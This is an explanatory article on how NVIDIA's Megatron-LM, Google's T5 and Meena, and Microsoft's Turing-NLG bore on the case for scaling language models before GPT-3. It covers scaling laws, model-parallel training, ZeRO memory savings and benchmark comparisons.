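# T5, Megatron-LM, Meena and Turing-NLG as evidence for scaling language models before GPT-3

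## What were these four models, and what was known about scaling when they appeared?

A language model is a program that estimates how probable each possible next word in a text is. It can write text when run repeatedly on its own output, and with some adaptation it can also translate, summarise or answer questions. Between August 2019 and February 2020, NVIDIA announced Megatron-LM, Google announced T5 and Meena, and Microsoft announced Turing-NLG, all of them unusually large or costly language models. In May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, which was about ten times the size of the largest of the four. The four earlier models are therefore the natural place to look for what an informed observer could have known about the value of size before GPT-3.

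### Size, error and cost

The size of a neural network is its number of parameters, or adjustable numbers. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or parts of words. During training, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the actual next token.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual token. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, so the loss is 1.39. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, here 4, which means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both, and the theoretical minimum of perplexity is one. Because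 perplexity is exponential in loss, a small relative change in loss makes a larger one in perplexity. For example, when loss falls 5%, from 3.00 to 2.85, perplexity falls 14%, from 20.1 to 17.3.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put it at roughly six operations per parameter per token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make the prediction, and about four are used to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training a one-billion-parameter model on ten billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

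In 2019 a language model usually went through two stages of training. Pre-training fitted it to a large body of raw text, and fine-tuning then adjusted its parameters on labelled examples of one task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, gives the typical number of labelled examples as thousands to hundreds of thousands. Few-shot prompting skips fine-tuning and leaves the parameters unchanged. The user places a few worked examples in the model's input, such as English words with their French translations, adds one unfinished example, and lets the model continue. For GPT-3 "a few" meant between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit in its input window of 2,048 tokens. In the zero-shot setting, the input contains no examples, only an instruction or a text to continue.

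### Three kinds of transformer

All these models are transformers or close variants. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2020) describes self-attention, the main building block of a transformer, as replacing each element of a sequence with a weighted average of the rest. The three kinds of model differ mainly in which elements that average may include.

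In a decoder-only transformer, each position uses only what precedes it, so the model can predict the next token and write text from left to right. OpenAI's GPT-2, the 8.3-billion-parameter Megatron-LM, Turing-NLG and GPT-3 all have this design. In an encoder-only transformer, each position uses the text on both sides. Google's BERT, the standard example, is trained to restore masked words, and the resulting model is better suited to classification and finding answers in a passage than to writing. An encoder-decoder transformer has both parts. The encoder processes the whole input, and the decoder uses the encoder's results to produce the output token by token. T5 works this way on every task. For example, the input "translate English to German: That is good." should produce "Das ist gut." Meena is also an encoder-decoder, with one encoder block for the conversation so far and thirteen decoder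 blocks for the reply.

These differences make parameter counts only a rough guide. In an encoder-decoder model, each token passes through only the encoder or the decoder, so T5, with 11 billion parameters, uses less computation per token than a decoder-only model of the same size.

### LAMBADA and WikiText-103

Two tests recur in the comparisons. One comes from *The LAMBADA dataset* (Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2016), which presents 10,022 passages from unpublished novels and asks for the last word of each. To ensure that the last sentence alone would not give the word away, two people in succession had to guess it from the whole passage, and then up to ten others, with three guesses each, had to fail when they saw only the last sentence. About one candidate passage in 25 met these conditions. In one passage, a woman reassures a man that she has already focused on her friend and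 he only has to click the shutter. The missing word is "camera", which he takes in the last sentence. None of the language models that Paperno and colleagues tried got more than 1% right.

WikiText-103 is a benchmark for measuring perplexity on encyclopaedic prose. Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, built it from Wikipedia articles that the site's editors had rated "Good" or "Featured". It has 103 million tokens for training and 60 articles for testing.

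Perplexities are comparable only when they are calculated over the same units. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019) note in *Megatron-LM* that the WikiText-103 test set has 245,566 tokens originally but 270,329 when split with their model's vocabulary. They correctly divided the total error by the original count and reported a perplexity of 10.8. Dividing by the larger count would have given about 8.7 for the same predictions. The 10.8 also can't be compared with the perplexity of 10.2 that Google reported for Meena, which was measured on different text (chat messages) with a different vocabulary.

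### From BERT to GPT-3

The order of events matters for any claim about who could have known what.

- **October 2018:** Google publishes BERT, whose larger version has 336 million parameters.
- **February 2019:** OpenAI announces GPT-2, with 1.5 billion.
- **August 2019:** NVIDIA announces Megatron-LM, with 8.3 billion.
- **October 2019:** Google publishes T5, whose largest version has 11 billion.
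- **January 2020:** OpenAI publishes its scaling-law paper, and Google presents Meena, with 2.6 billion.
- **February 2020:** Microsoft announces Turing-NLG, with 17 billion.
- **May 2020:** OpenAI publishes GPT-3, with 175 billion.

BERT and GPT-2 were the two starting points, and they took different approaches. BERT's approach, fine-tuning a pre-trained model for each task, was the one to follow for high scores. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) added a single output layer to the model for each task and set new records on eleven language tasks, with a gain of 7.7 points on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

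*Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) describes GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text, with more than ten times the parameters of its predecessor, GPT. OpenAI at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse and released smaller versions in stages. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports results for four sizes of the model, all tested zero-shot, with no task-specific training. As the model grew from 117 million parameters to 345 million, 762 million and 1.5 billion, perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 37.5 to 26.4, 22.1 and 17.5. LAMBADA accuracy rose from 46% to 63%, but the 63% depends on a filter that excludes common function words as answers. Without the filter, the largest model scored 53%. That model still underfitted its training text, meaning it could have learned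 more from it, and OpenAI expected further gains from more compute and data.

GPT-2's results on practical tasks were much weaker. It scored 55 on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, matching or beating three of four baseline systems without the 127,000 training examples those systems used. By the time GPT-3 appeared, the best fine-tuned systems scored more than 35 points higher. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, GPT-2 scored only 4%.

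The four models that followed took up one or other of these lines.

| Model | Maker | Date | Parameters | Design | Training text | What the maker released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | NVIDIA | August 2019 | 8.3 billion | Decoder-only, after GPT-2 | 174 GB of Wikipedia, news, stories and web pages | Training and evaluation code |
| T5-11B | Google | October 2019 | 11 billion | Encoder-decoder | C4, about 750 GB of cleaned web text | Code, data set and trained models |
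| Meena | Google | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | Encoder-decoder (Evolved Transformer) | 341 GB of social-media conversations | Sample conversations |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion | Decoder-only, after GPT-2 | Same type of data as Megatron-LM | Private demonstration for a small group of academics |

Meena belongs in this group because of how long it was trained, though its parameter count makes it look out of place. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) report training it for 30 days on 2,048 processor cores, with 164 passes over the data.

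Researchers in this period already knew that bigger models tend to do better. Raffel and colleagues treat it as common knowledge and cite papers going back to 2016, and Microsoft introduced Turing-NLG as "following the trend that larger natural language models lead to better results". But earlier researchers had found that BERT got worse when they enlarged it past 336 million parameters, and Shoeybi and colleagues had to rearrange its layers before larger versions performed better. Nobody outside OpenAI had published a formula that quantified the benefit of size for large transformer language models over a wide range of sizes.

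### The scaling law of January 2020

Kaplan and colleagues supplied one. They trained transformers that ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens of web text, and found that, when data is ample and training runs to convergence, loss follows a power law in size:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076, with N_c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding the embedding tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers. The constant N_c depends on the vocabulary and has no deeper meaning, so the important part of the law is that loss is proportional to N to the power −0.076. Doubling the size multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, which is a reduction of about 5% whether the model grows from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two billion. A tenfold increase multiplies the loss by 0.84. The network's shape mattered much less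 than its size, since a 40-fold change in the ratio of width to depth changed the loss only slightly.

An outsider could have estimated a similar exponent a year earlier from the published GPT-2 results. By Kaplan and colleagues' parameter count, the largest GPT-2 model is 17 times the size of the smallest, and the WikiText-103 perplexities that Radford and colleagues published imply an exponent of about 0.08. The fit is weak because it rests on four models and one test, and the exponent between neighbouring sizes varies from about 0.07 to 0.11. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper covered a wider range with better controls, and it also gave advice on how to spend a compute budget. For ten times the compute, it recommended a model about five times larger and only about twice the data, and it concluded that "big models may be more important than big data".

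That advice follows from the sample efficiency of larger models, which reach any given loss with fewer tokens and fewer training steps. A fixed budget therefore lowers the loss more when spent on size, even though in their own fits doubling the data lowers the loss slightly more than doubling the size does. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which traces GPT-3 and similar models to this recommendation, discusses this apparent conflict.

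Kaplan and colleagues had serious reservations about the law they proposed. They had no theory to explain it, and so no principled way to tell where it would stop holding. It had to stop somewhere, because text is never perfectly predictable. They also found a contradiction in their equations, since the loss predicted for larger compute budgets eventually drops below what the slowly growing data would allow. The two curves cross at around 10¹² parameters, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way, so by OpenAI's own published estimate, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters put it within the range where the trend might fail. The researchers also left open whether a lower loss would mean better performance on tasks that people care about.

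### The 175-billion-parameter bet

All ten people who wrote the scaling-law paper also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, and the second work reads as a test of the first. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a dense decoder-only model largely of the GPT-2 design, with 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, using NVIDIA V100 processors in a cluster that Microsoft provided. Brown and colleagues describe it as having ten times more parameters than "any previous non-sparse language model", a comparison with Turing-NLG. They specify "non-sparse" because a sparse model uses only a small share of its parameters on each token, so it can have far more parameters for the same amount of computation. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2, the largest language model OpenAI had previously published, and also more than a hundred times larger than the models in the scaling-law paper.

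The decision to train GPT-3 involved two separate gambles. The first was that loss would keep falling at sizes no one had tried, as a fitted law predicted. The second was that lower loss would let the model perform tasks from a handful of examples in the prompt, without fine-tuning. Here there were only GPT-2's weak zero-shot scores and the hope that they would improve with size, which Brown and colleagues called "plausible" and set out to test on GPT-3 and seven smaller models.

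Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft had all trained models larger than GPT-2, so they had not ignored scale. The narrower question is why none of them, before May 2020, trained a dense, general-purpose, left-to-right model in the hundred-billion-parameter range and judged it by what it could do from a prompt. Microsoft's case is the strangest, because it announced a model a tenth of that size while supplying the machines for GPT-3.

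## What did NVIDIA's Megatron-LM show by enlarging GPT-2 to 8.3 billion parameters?

Megatron-LM was the earliest of the four models and the most direct test of whether GPT-2's gains would continue. NVIDIA kept GPT-2's design and training task, made the network 5.6 times larger, and tested it on WikiText-103 and LAMBADA. The main obstacle was memory, because no single processor of the time could hold a model that large during training.

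### Why the model did not fit

The parameters themselves take up the smaller part of the memory needed for training. In *ZeRO*, a Microsoft paper on training memory, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) counted 16 bytes per parameter under the usual training method, and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) follows the same convention. Two bytes hold the parameter in 16-bit precision, and two hold its gradient, a number that indicates which way and how strongly to adjust it. The other 12 are used by the optimiser, the algorithm that makes the adjustments, to store a more precise copy of the parameter and two running statistics of past gradients, at four bytes each.

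GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters therefore take up 3 GB in storage but at least 24 GB in training. Training also requires memory for activations, the intermediate results used to calculate gradients. For GPT-2, these take up about 60 GB when the model processes 32 sequences of about a thousand tokens at once. Discarding most of them and recomputing them later reduces this to about 8 GB but requires a third more computation.

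NVIDIA's V100 processor had 32 GB of memory. According to *MegatronLM*, NVIDIA's web account of the project, a model with 1.2 billion parameters fit on one V100. At 16 bytes each, 8.3 billion parameters take up 133 GB, which is more than four V100s can hold, even before counting activations.

Data parallelism, the ordinary way to train on many processors, doesn't reduce the memory each processor needs for the model. Each one holds a complete copy and works on different text, and the processors then average their gradients. Pipeline parallelism does save memory, because it places different layers on different processors and passes small batches of text through them in turn. But the later processors wait at the start of each step and the earlier ones wait at the end. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*,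 put the idle time in a simple pipeline at (p − 1)/m of the useful time, where p is the number of stages and m the number of small batches. With eight stages, idle time is about 88% of useful time for eight batches and about 11% for 64.

NVIDIA instead divided each layer among several processors, a form of model parallelism now called tensor parallelism. Google's Mesh-TensorFlow software could already do this, but NVIDIA's version was easier to adopt because it needed no special compiler and only a few added operations in existing code for PyTorch, a standard programming library.

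### Dividing a layer

Each transformer layer has a self-attention block and a feed-forward block. The feed-forward block takes a table of numbers X, with one row per token, multiplies it by a matrix A, applies a nonlinear function called GeLU to every number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix B:

Y = GeLU(XA), Z = YB

NVIDIA cut matrix A by columns and matrix B by rows so that the processors would exchange as little data as possible.

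A tiny case shows why. Let X be the single row (1, 2), and let A have the rows (5, 1) and (−2, 1). For simplicity, replace GeLU with a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone. On one processor, XA is (1×5 + 2×(−2), 1×1 + 2×1) = (1, 3), and the function leaves it unchanged. Two processors can divide the work in either of these ways:

| How A is cut | Processor 1 computes | Processor 2 computes | After the function | Combined |
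|---|---|---|---|---|
| By columns | 1 | 3 | 1 and 3 | (1, 3), correct |
| By rows | (5, 1) | (−4, 2) | (5, 1) and (0, 2) | (5, 3), wrong |

Splitting A by columns gives each processor complete entries of XA, so it can apply the function immediately. If A were split by rows instead, each processor would have only part of every entry. The processors would have to stop and add their parts together before applying the function, because applying it to each part and then adding the results would give a different answer.

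The column cut also leaves the data in the right place for the next multiplication. Let B have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 4). Processor 1 holds the number 1 and the first row of B, and computes (2, 1). Processor 2 holds the number 3 and the second row, and computes (3, 12). Their sum is (5, 13), which equals YB. Only this last addition, called an all-reduce, requires communication. The processors add up their partial results and each receives the total.

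Self-attention divides even more naturally, because a transformer already runs several attention calculations side by side, called heads, each with its own share of the parameters. Each processor computes some of the heads independently, and the matrix that merges their outputs is split by rows, like B. The largest Megatron-LM model had 24 heads, so each of eight processors computed three.

Each block therefore needs one all-reduce when the model makes its predictions and another when training computes the gradients, or four for each two-block layer. With 72 layers, a group of eight processors performs at least 288 all-reduces at every training step, each on about 25 million numbers if the group handles its eight sequences together. Because this traffic is still heavy, NVIDIA kept each group inside one server, where data moved at 300 GB per second, compared with 100 GB per second between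 servers.

### The training run

NVIDIA used 512 V100 GPUs in 32 servers, divided into 64 groups of eight. Each group held one copy of the model, with tensor parallelism within groups and data parallelism across them. The system sustained 15.1 petaFLOP/s, or 15.1 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. A single V100 training the 1.2-billion-parameter model had sustained 39 teraFLOP/s. At that rate, 512 GPUs would have reached 20.0 petaFLOP/s, so the large run achieved 76% of perfect scaling. The single-GPU rate was 30% of the V100's theoretical peak, which puts the large run at about 23% of peak.

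The 174 GB of training text came to about 40 million documents after NVIDIA had removed near-duplicates and anything shorter than 128 tokens. Training lasted 300,000 steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens:

300,000 × 512 × 1,024 ≈ 157 billion tokens

One pass over the text took 68,507 steps, and training made about 4.4 passes. Shoeybi and colleagues report 2.1 days per pass for the largest model, or a little over nine days in total. An estimate from the compute figures roughly agrees, at about eight days. Six operations per parameter per token comes to 7.8 × 10²¹ operations, which would take six days at 15.1 petaFLOP/s, and recomputing the activations adds a third.

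### Three sizes, the same text

NVIDIA trained three sizes of the model on the same number of tokens and tested them without any fine-tuning.

| Parameters | Processors | WikiText-103 perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 64 | 19.31 | 45.18% |
| 2.5 billion | 128 | 12.76 | 61.73% |
| 8.3 billion | 512 | 10.81 | 66.51% |

Both measures improved with each increase in model size. On held-out text from NVIDIA's own collection, the largest model reached a perplexity of 9.27, and larger models reached any given perplexity in fewer training steps. The previous records were a perplexity of 15.79 on WikiText-103 and GPT-2's accuracy of 63.24% on LAMBADA. The LAMBADA gain is larger than it looks, because NVIDIA did not use the word filter that had raised GPT-2's score. NVIDIA also counted an answer as correct only if the model predicted every token in the word.

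The WikiText-103 record needs more caution because NVIDIA's training text included Wikipedia, which Radford and colleagues had excluded from GPT-2's. At nearly equal size, NVIDIA's 355-million-parameter model scored 19.3, against 26.4 for the 345-million-parameter GPT-2. Part of the fall from GPT-2's 17.5 to Megatron-LM's 10.8 therefore probably came from training on more text and more suitable text. The three NVIDIA models are better evidence about size, since they were trained on the same text for the same number of tokens and tested in the same way.

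Training on Wikipedia could also let a model memorise the test articles. NVIDIA removed the WikiText-103 test articles from the training text, then measured what share of the eight-word sequences in each test set still occurred in it. Shoeybi and colleagues found at most 10.8% for WikiText-103 and 1.4% for LAMBADA. For comparison, about 9% of the WikiText-103 test set's sequences also occur in the benchmark's own training articles, because stock phrases recur across an encyclopaedia. For LAMBADA, whose passages come from novels, the team left out a collection of books that it used elsewhere. These checks miss paraphrases, but they make it unlikely that copied test passages explain the improvement.

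### The BERT that got worse when it grew

In contrast to these results, *ALBERT* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a Google paper from September 2019, reported that a larger model did worse. Doubling the width of the larger BERT increased it from 334 million parameters to 1.27 billion. Its accuracy on RACE, a multiple-choice reading test from English exams for Chinese schoolchildren, fell from 73.9% to 54.3%. A second table in the paper gives the enlarged model only 39.7%, without explaining the difference. Guessing among RACE's four options would give 25%. The enlarged model also did worse on every task than the smallest standard BERT, which had 108 million parameters.

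ALBERT's developers saw no obvious sign of over-fitting, in which a model learns its training text too closely and then does badly on new text. They concluded that scaling up was "not as easy as simply increasing model size", and listed "unexpected model degradation" among the obstacles. To address this, they designed ALBERT to use the same parameters in every layer. Its largest version had only 233 million parameters, and a combination of several ALBERT models scored 89.4% on RACE, a reading-comprehension test. A reader could reasonably have concluded that the BERT design stopped benefiting from size at about a third of a billion parameters.

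NVIDIA found a different cause, and reported it in a later revision of the Megatron-LM paper. It lay in the order of two routine operations. A residual connection adds the input of a block to its output, so that each block only has to compute a correction. Layer normalisation rescales a token's numbers so that they have a standard average and spread. If x is the input of a block and F is what the block computes, the two arrangements are:

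- **original BERT:** output = LayerNorm(x + F(x))
- **rearranged:** output = x + F(LayerNorm(x))

In the original order, each block adds its output to its input x and then normalises the sum, while in the rearranged order it normalises only the copy of x it computes on and adds its output to the unnormalised x. GPT-2 already used the rearranged order, which may be why NVIDIA's enlarged GPT-2 did not have this problem.

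Shoeybi and colleagues compared the arrangements by training BERT models with 336 million and 752 million parameters. The original arrangement worked at the smaller size but became unstable at the larger one, where the rearranged version trained steadily to a lower loss. They then trained the rearranged model at three sizes and fine-tuned each on several tasks, including MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, and SQuAD 2.0, which tests question answering about a passage and includes some unanswerable questions.

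| Parameters | Perplexity on masked words | MNLI | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 336 million | 1.58 | 89.7 | 88.1 | 83.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.30 | 90.9 | 90.2 | 87.3% |
| 3.9 billion | 1.16 | 91.4 | 91.2 | 89.5% |

Every score rose with model size. The 1.3-billion-parameter model had the same width and number of layers as the one that had failed at Google. The 3.9-billion-parameter model scored highest, even though it trained for 1.5 million steps and the others trained for 2 million. Several models combined reached 90.9% on RACE, beating ALBERT's record.

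Xiong, Yang and colleagues offered a theoretical explanation in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020). They proved that, in a simplified transformer, the original order produces large gradients near the output layer at the start of training. Large parameter adjustments at that point make training unstable, so practitioners had to start with tiny adjustments and increase them gradually, a procedure called warm-up. On BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, a German-to-English model with the original order scored about 34 with warm-up and 8.45 without it. Models with the rearranged order did not need warm-up. The explanation isn't settled. *A Survey of Transformers* (2021) describes a rival view that the original order gives each block's own computation too much weight in the total, so the model's output shifts too far when its parameters change.

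NVIDIA did not repeat Google's experiment exactly. Lan and colleagues had trained on 16 GB of text, with larger batches, a different optimiser and the same learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment) for every model. If Xiong and colleagues are right, a lower learning rate might also have fixed the large BERT, and neither team reports trying that. But the comparison at 752 million parameters does isolate the effect of the order of operations, and the later results show that BERT's training task did not prevent improvement up to 3.9 billion. Lan and colleagues left the failed model out of the final version of their paper, but *Leveraging Natural Supervision for Language Representation Learning and Generation* (2022), which incorporates the ALBERT study, still gives the 54.3% as evidence that a larger model can be worse.

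This may be NVIDIA's most useful contribution to the case for scaling. A design fault that did no visible harm in small models had looked like a limit to the benefit of size. Worse performance at some size is therefore weak evidence of a ceiling until someone has ruled out faults in training. The episode was also a warning to anyone planning a much larger model. A design that works at one size can fail at little more than twice that size, and nobody could know which other faults would appear at a hundred billion parameters.

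### What NVIDIA expected next

Shoeybi and colleagues called further increases in scale a promising line of work, but said a model above 16 billion parameters would need more memory than the 16 processors in NVIDIA's largest server had in total. They proposed spreading such models over several servers and combining tensor parallelism with pipeline parallelism.

Megatron-LM's method worked badly when a model was spread across servers. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used it to run a 40-billion-parameter model on two servers, each V100 managed about 5 teraFLOP/s, less than 5% of its peak, because the all-reduces had to cross the slower links between servers. Their solution was to divide the optimiser's data and the gradients among processors that would otherwise have kept identical copies. Slides from the 2020 Hot Chips conference confirm that Microsoft used this technique with Megatron-LM's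 code for Turing-NLG, whose 17 billion parameters were just past NVIDIA's 16-billion limit. NVIDIA's own proposal, to combine tensor parallelism inside servers with pipelines between them, also worked. By 2021, Narayanan and colleagues were using it to run training steps on a trillion-parameter model with 3,072 newer processors. The 16-billion limit therefore came from software and the links between machines, and engineers got past it within months.

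The Megatron-LM paper also lists plans to train other kinds of model such as T5, test large models on summarisation, conversation and question answering, and use them to teach smaller ones. When Shoeybi and colleagues presented the project in March 2020, their plans included question answering and chatbots with controllable personalities.

NVIDIA's researchers did not fit a scaling curve to their results, although three sizes trained on equal amounts of text allow a rough one. If parameters are counted without embeddings, as Kaplan and colleagues count them, the step from the 355-million-parameter model to the 2.5-billion one implies an exponent of about 0.073 on WikiText-103, close to the 0.076 of the scaling law. The step from 2.5 billion to 8.3 billion implies only about 0.055. Three models are too few to explain the drop, but it could mean that increasing size was beginning to help less,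 or that the largest model had not trained for long enough. Its validation perplexity was still falling when training stopped, and the scaling law assumes training to convergence.

The Megatron-LM researchers did not try few-shot prompting. WikiText-103 and LAMBADA both test how well a model predicts text, which the 8.3-billion-parameter model was trained to do, and the BERT models reached their scores through fine-tuning. Megatron-LM therefore supported the expectation that loss would keep falling with size, but it gave no evidence on whether a larger model could learn a new task from its prompt.

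## Did Microsoft's doubling to 17 billion parameters show diminishing returns?

Microsoft announced Turing-NLG on 10 February 2020. It had the same basic design as NVIDIA's Megatron-LM, the same type of training text and about twice the parameters. It beat Megatron-LM only slightly on WikiText-103 and LAMBADA, and in April a group of language researchers cited the LAMBADA scores as a reason not to keep building larger models. The gain was smaller than the scaling law predicted, but a shortage of text and an unfinished training schedule could explain much of the shortfall, so the shortfall is weak evidence that size had stopped helping.

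### A wider Megatron-LM

Microsoft built Turing-NLG with 78 layers, 28 attention heads and a hidden size of 4,256, which is how many numbers represent each token inside the network. Megatron-LM had 72 layers and a hidden size of 3,072. A standard transformer layer has about 12 × h² parameters, where h is the hidden size, so the layers of Turing-NLG contain:

12 × 78 × 4,256² ≈ 17.0 billion parameters

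The embedding tables add about 0.2 billion parameters. Most of the growth came from width, since the number of layers rose by 8% while the square of the hidden size, h², rose by 92%.

Microsoft trained its model for 300,000 steps with the same batch size as NVIDIA's, so each model was trained on 157 billion tokens. On paper, comparing the two is a fairly clean test of what doubling the size does.

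### How ZeRO removed duplicate copies

Microsoft used NVIDIA's Megatron-LM code to divide each layer among several GPUs. It combined this code with its own training library, DeepSpeed, which VentureBeat reported was released as open source the same day. DeepSpeed's most important component here was ZeRO, the Zero Redundancy Optimizer.

Ordinary data parallelism wastes memory. If 64 GPUs each hold a copy of a model, they also hold 64 identical copies of the optimiser's data, which takes up 12 of the 16 bytes that each parameter needs in training. ZeRO makes each GPU responsible for adjusting only one sixty-fourth of the parameters, so it has to store only that share of the optimiser's data. Rajbhandari and colleagues describe three stages, and work out the memory each would need for a model with 7.5 billion parameters on 64 GPUs:

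| What the GPUs divide among themselves | Bytes per parameter on each GPU | Memory on each GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary data parallelism) | 16 | 120 GB |
| Optimiser's data | 4 + 12/64 | 31.4 GB |
| Optimiser's data and gradients | 2 + 14/64 | 16.6 GB |
| Optimiser's data, gradients and parameters | 16/64 | 1.9 GB |

The first two stages of ZeRO need no extra communication. GPUs normally average their gradients in two rounds. In the first, each GPU receives and adds up the gradients from all GPUs for one share of the parameters. In the second, it sends its totals to the others, and every GPU then makes the same update to its own full copy of the model. With ZeRO, each GPU updates its share of the parameters between the two rounds and sends out the new parameters instead of the gradients, which is the same amount of data. The third stage requires 50% more traffic because GPUs must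 fetch parameters from one another whenever they need them.

Microsoft's Project Turing group trained Turing-NLG with the first two stages of ZeRO, which Rajbhandari and colleagues had implemented. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model's weights, gradients and optimizer states would take up about 275 GB. Splitting the model across four GPUs would put 69 GB on each, far more than the 32 GB on a V100, so Megatron-LM's code alone would have needed a sixteen-way split. With ZeRO, a four-way split needs only about 9.5 GB per GPU, which leaves room for activations.

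This explains Microsoft's claim that 256 GPUs were enough where Megatron-LM alone would have needed 1,024. Both arrangements have 64 groups of GPUs, each processing eight of the 512 sequences in a step, but Microsoft's groups have four GPUs instead of sixteen. The total amount of arithmetic is the same, but the smaller groups use their GPUs more efficiently because each GPU works on a larger piece of every layer and spends less time exchanging results. Microsoft said this cut training time by a factor of three, presumably with the same number of GPUs. Rajbhandari and colleagues report 41.4 teraFLOP/s per GPU for Turing-NLG, about 40% more than NVIDIA had achieved in its 8.3-billion-parameter run.

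ZeRO also reduces the memory needed for activations. When several GPUs share a layer, Megatron-LM's code keeps a full copy of the saved activations on each one. Dividing them among sixteen GPUs instead would cut the memory they use in a 100-billion-parameter model from about 33 GB per GPU to about 2 GB.

Microsoft intended its DeepSpeed library for much larger models than Turing-NLG. Its announcement of the library, *ZeRO & DeepSpeed*, promised to make models with 100 billion parameters trainable. By May 2020 Rajbhandari and colleagues had run training steps on models of up to 170 billion parameters with 400 V100s, though they had not trained one to completion. They thought a model with a trillion parameters would also fit in the memory of 1,024 GPUs, but that training it would probably take over a year. The main obstacle was now the amount of computation rather than memory.

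### Questions and summaries

Most of Microsoft's announcement is about practical uses, and Turing-NLG wrote the summary that opens it. One test was to answer search questions in full sentences. For example, the model was given a passage about the singer Jason Mraz and asked whom he had been engaged to. The desired answer was "Jason Mraz was engaged to Tristan Prettyman", where a search engine would only highlight the name. Microsoft had human annotators rate the answers for factual and grammatical correctness, because ROUGE, the usual automatic score, only measures how many words an answer shares with a reference text. The annotators compared Turing-NLG with Microsoft's previous system, an LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time.

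Microsoft had at most 100,000 training examples for this task. It reports that Turing-NLG overtook the LSTM after a few thousand examples, although the LSTM had gone through the same data several times. The company concluded that a larger pre-trained model needs fewer labelled examples, which matters commercially because labelled examples are expensive.

The comparison does not establish this conclusion, though it may be right, because the two systems differ in architecture and pre-training as well as in size. A 1-billion-parameter transformer with the same pre-training might also have overtaken the LSTM after a few thousand examples, and Microsoft does not report testing one.

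The announcement also shows Turing-NLG answering factual questions from what it had learned in pre-training, without a passage to consult. Microsoft calls this "zero shot", but OpenAI used the term to mean that the model had no worked examples of the task. Microsoft gives only a few sample answers and no score, so the results can't be compared with GPT-2's 4% on Natural Questions.

For summarisation, Microsoft fine-tuned the model on nearly all the public data sets at once, about four million examples, and compared its ROUGE scores with those of earlier systems and PEGASUS, another recent transformer. Microsoft's heading for this section mentions "less supervision", which is hard to reconcile with four million labelled examples. The sample summaries are mostly fluent, though one contains the ungrammatical phrase "what going to type next". As with the question-answering test, Microsoft fine-tuned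 only one size of model, so the results are evidence that Turing-NLG was useful but provide little evidence of how much its size contributed.

### A small gain and a large conclusion

Turing-NLG can be compared with Megatron-LM on WikiText-103 and LAMBADA. *Bigger is Better*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 10.81 to 10.21 and accuracy on LAMBADA rose from 66.51% to 67.98%, both records at the time.

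Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues were more pessimistic about the same numbers in *Experience Grounds Language* (2020). They pointed out that GPT-2, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG scored within a few points of each other on LAMBADA, all below 68%, although the largest had more than ten times the parameters of the smallest. They argued that expanding hardware and data by further orders of magnitude "is not the path forward".

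They used LAMBADA only to illustrate their wider argument that people understand language through shared experience of the world, so a model trained on text alone will miss part of what words mean. They described five widening "world scopes" (a single collection of texts, the internet, perception, physical action and social life) and urged researchers to move beyond the second.

That argument could be correct even if larger models kept scoring better on LAMBADA, but the scores were a poor illustration of it. GPT-2 scored 63.24% with a filter against common function words and 52.66% without it. NVIDIA and Microsoft used no filter, so the comparable gap between GPT-2 and Turing-NLG is 15.3 points rather than 4.7. Microsoft warned readers about this in a footnote to the announcement that Bisk and colleagues cite.

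The filter does not affect the comparison between Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG, where the gain was only 1.5 points, or about 76 of the 5,153 passages in LAMBADA's test set. Each model's score could easily have moved by half a point or more with a different sample of passages, so one doubling measured on one test of this size cannot reliably distinguish a gain of one point from a gain of two.

### Gains per doubling

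Parameter counts grow by different ratios from one model to the next, so the fair comparison is the gain per doubling of parameters. The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of sizes. For example, going from 355 million to 2.5 billion parameters is a 7.04-fold increase, or 2.82 doublings, so a gain of 16.55 points is 5.9 points per doubling.

| Step | Doublings | LAMBADA gain | Points per doubling |
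|---|---|---|---|
| 355 million to 2.5 billion (both Megatron-LM) | 2.82 | 16.55 | 5.9 |
| 2.5 billion to 8.3 billion (both Megatron-LM) | 1.73 | 4.78 | 2.8 |
| 8.3 billion (Megatron-LM) to 17 billion (Turing-NLG) | 1.03 | 1.47 | 1.4 |
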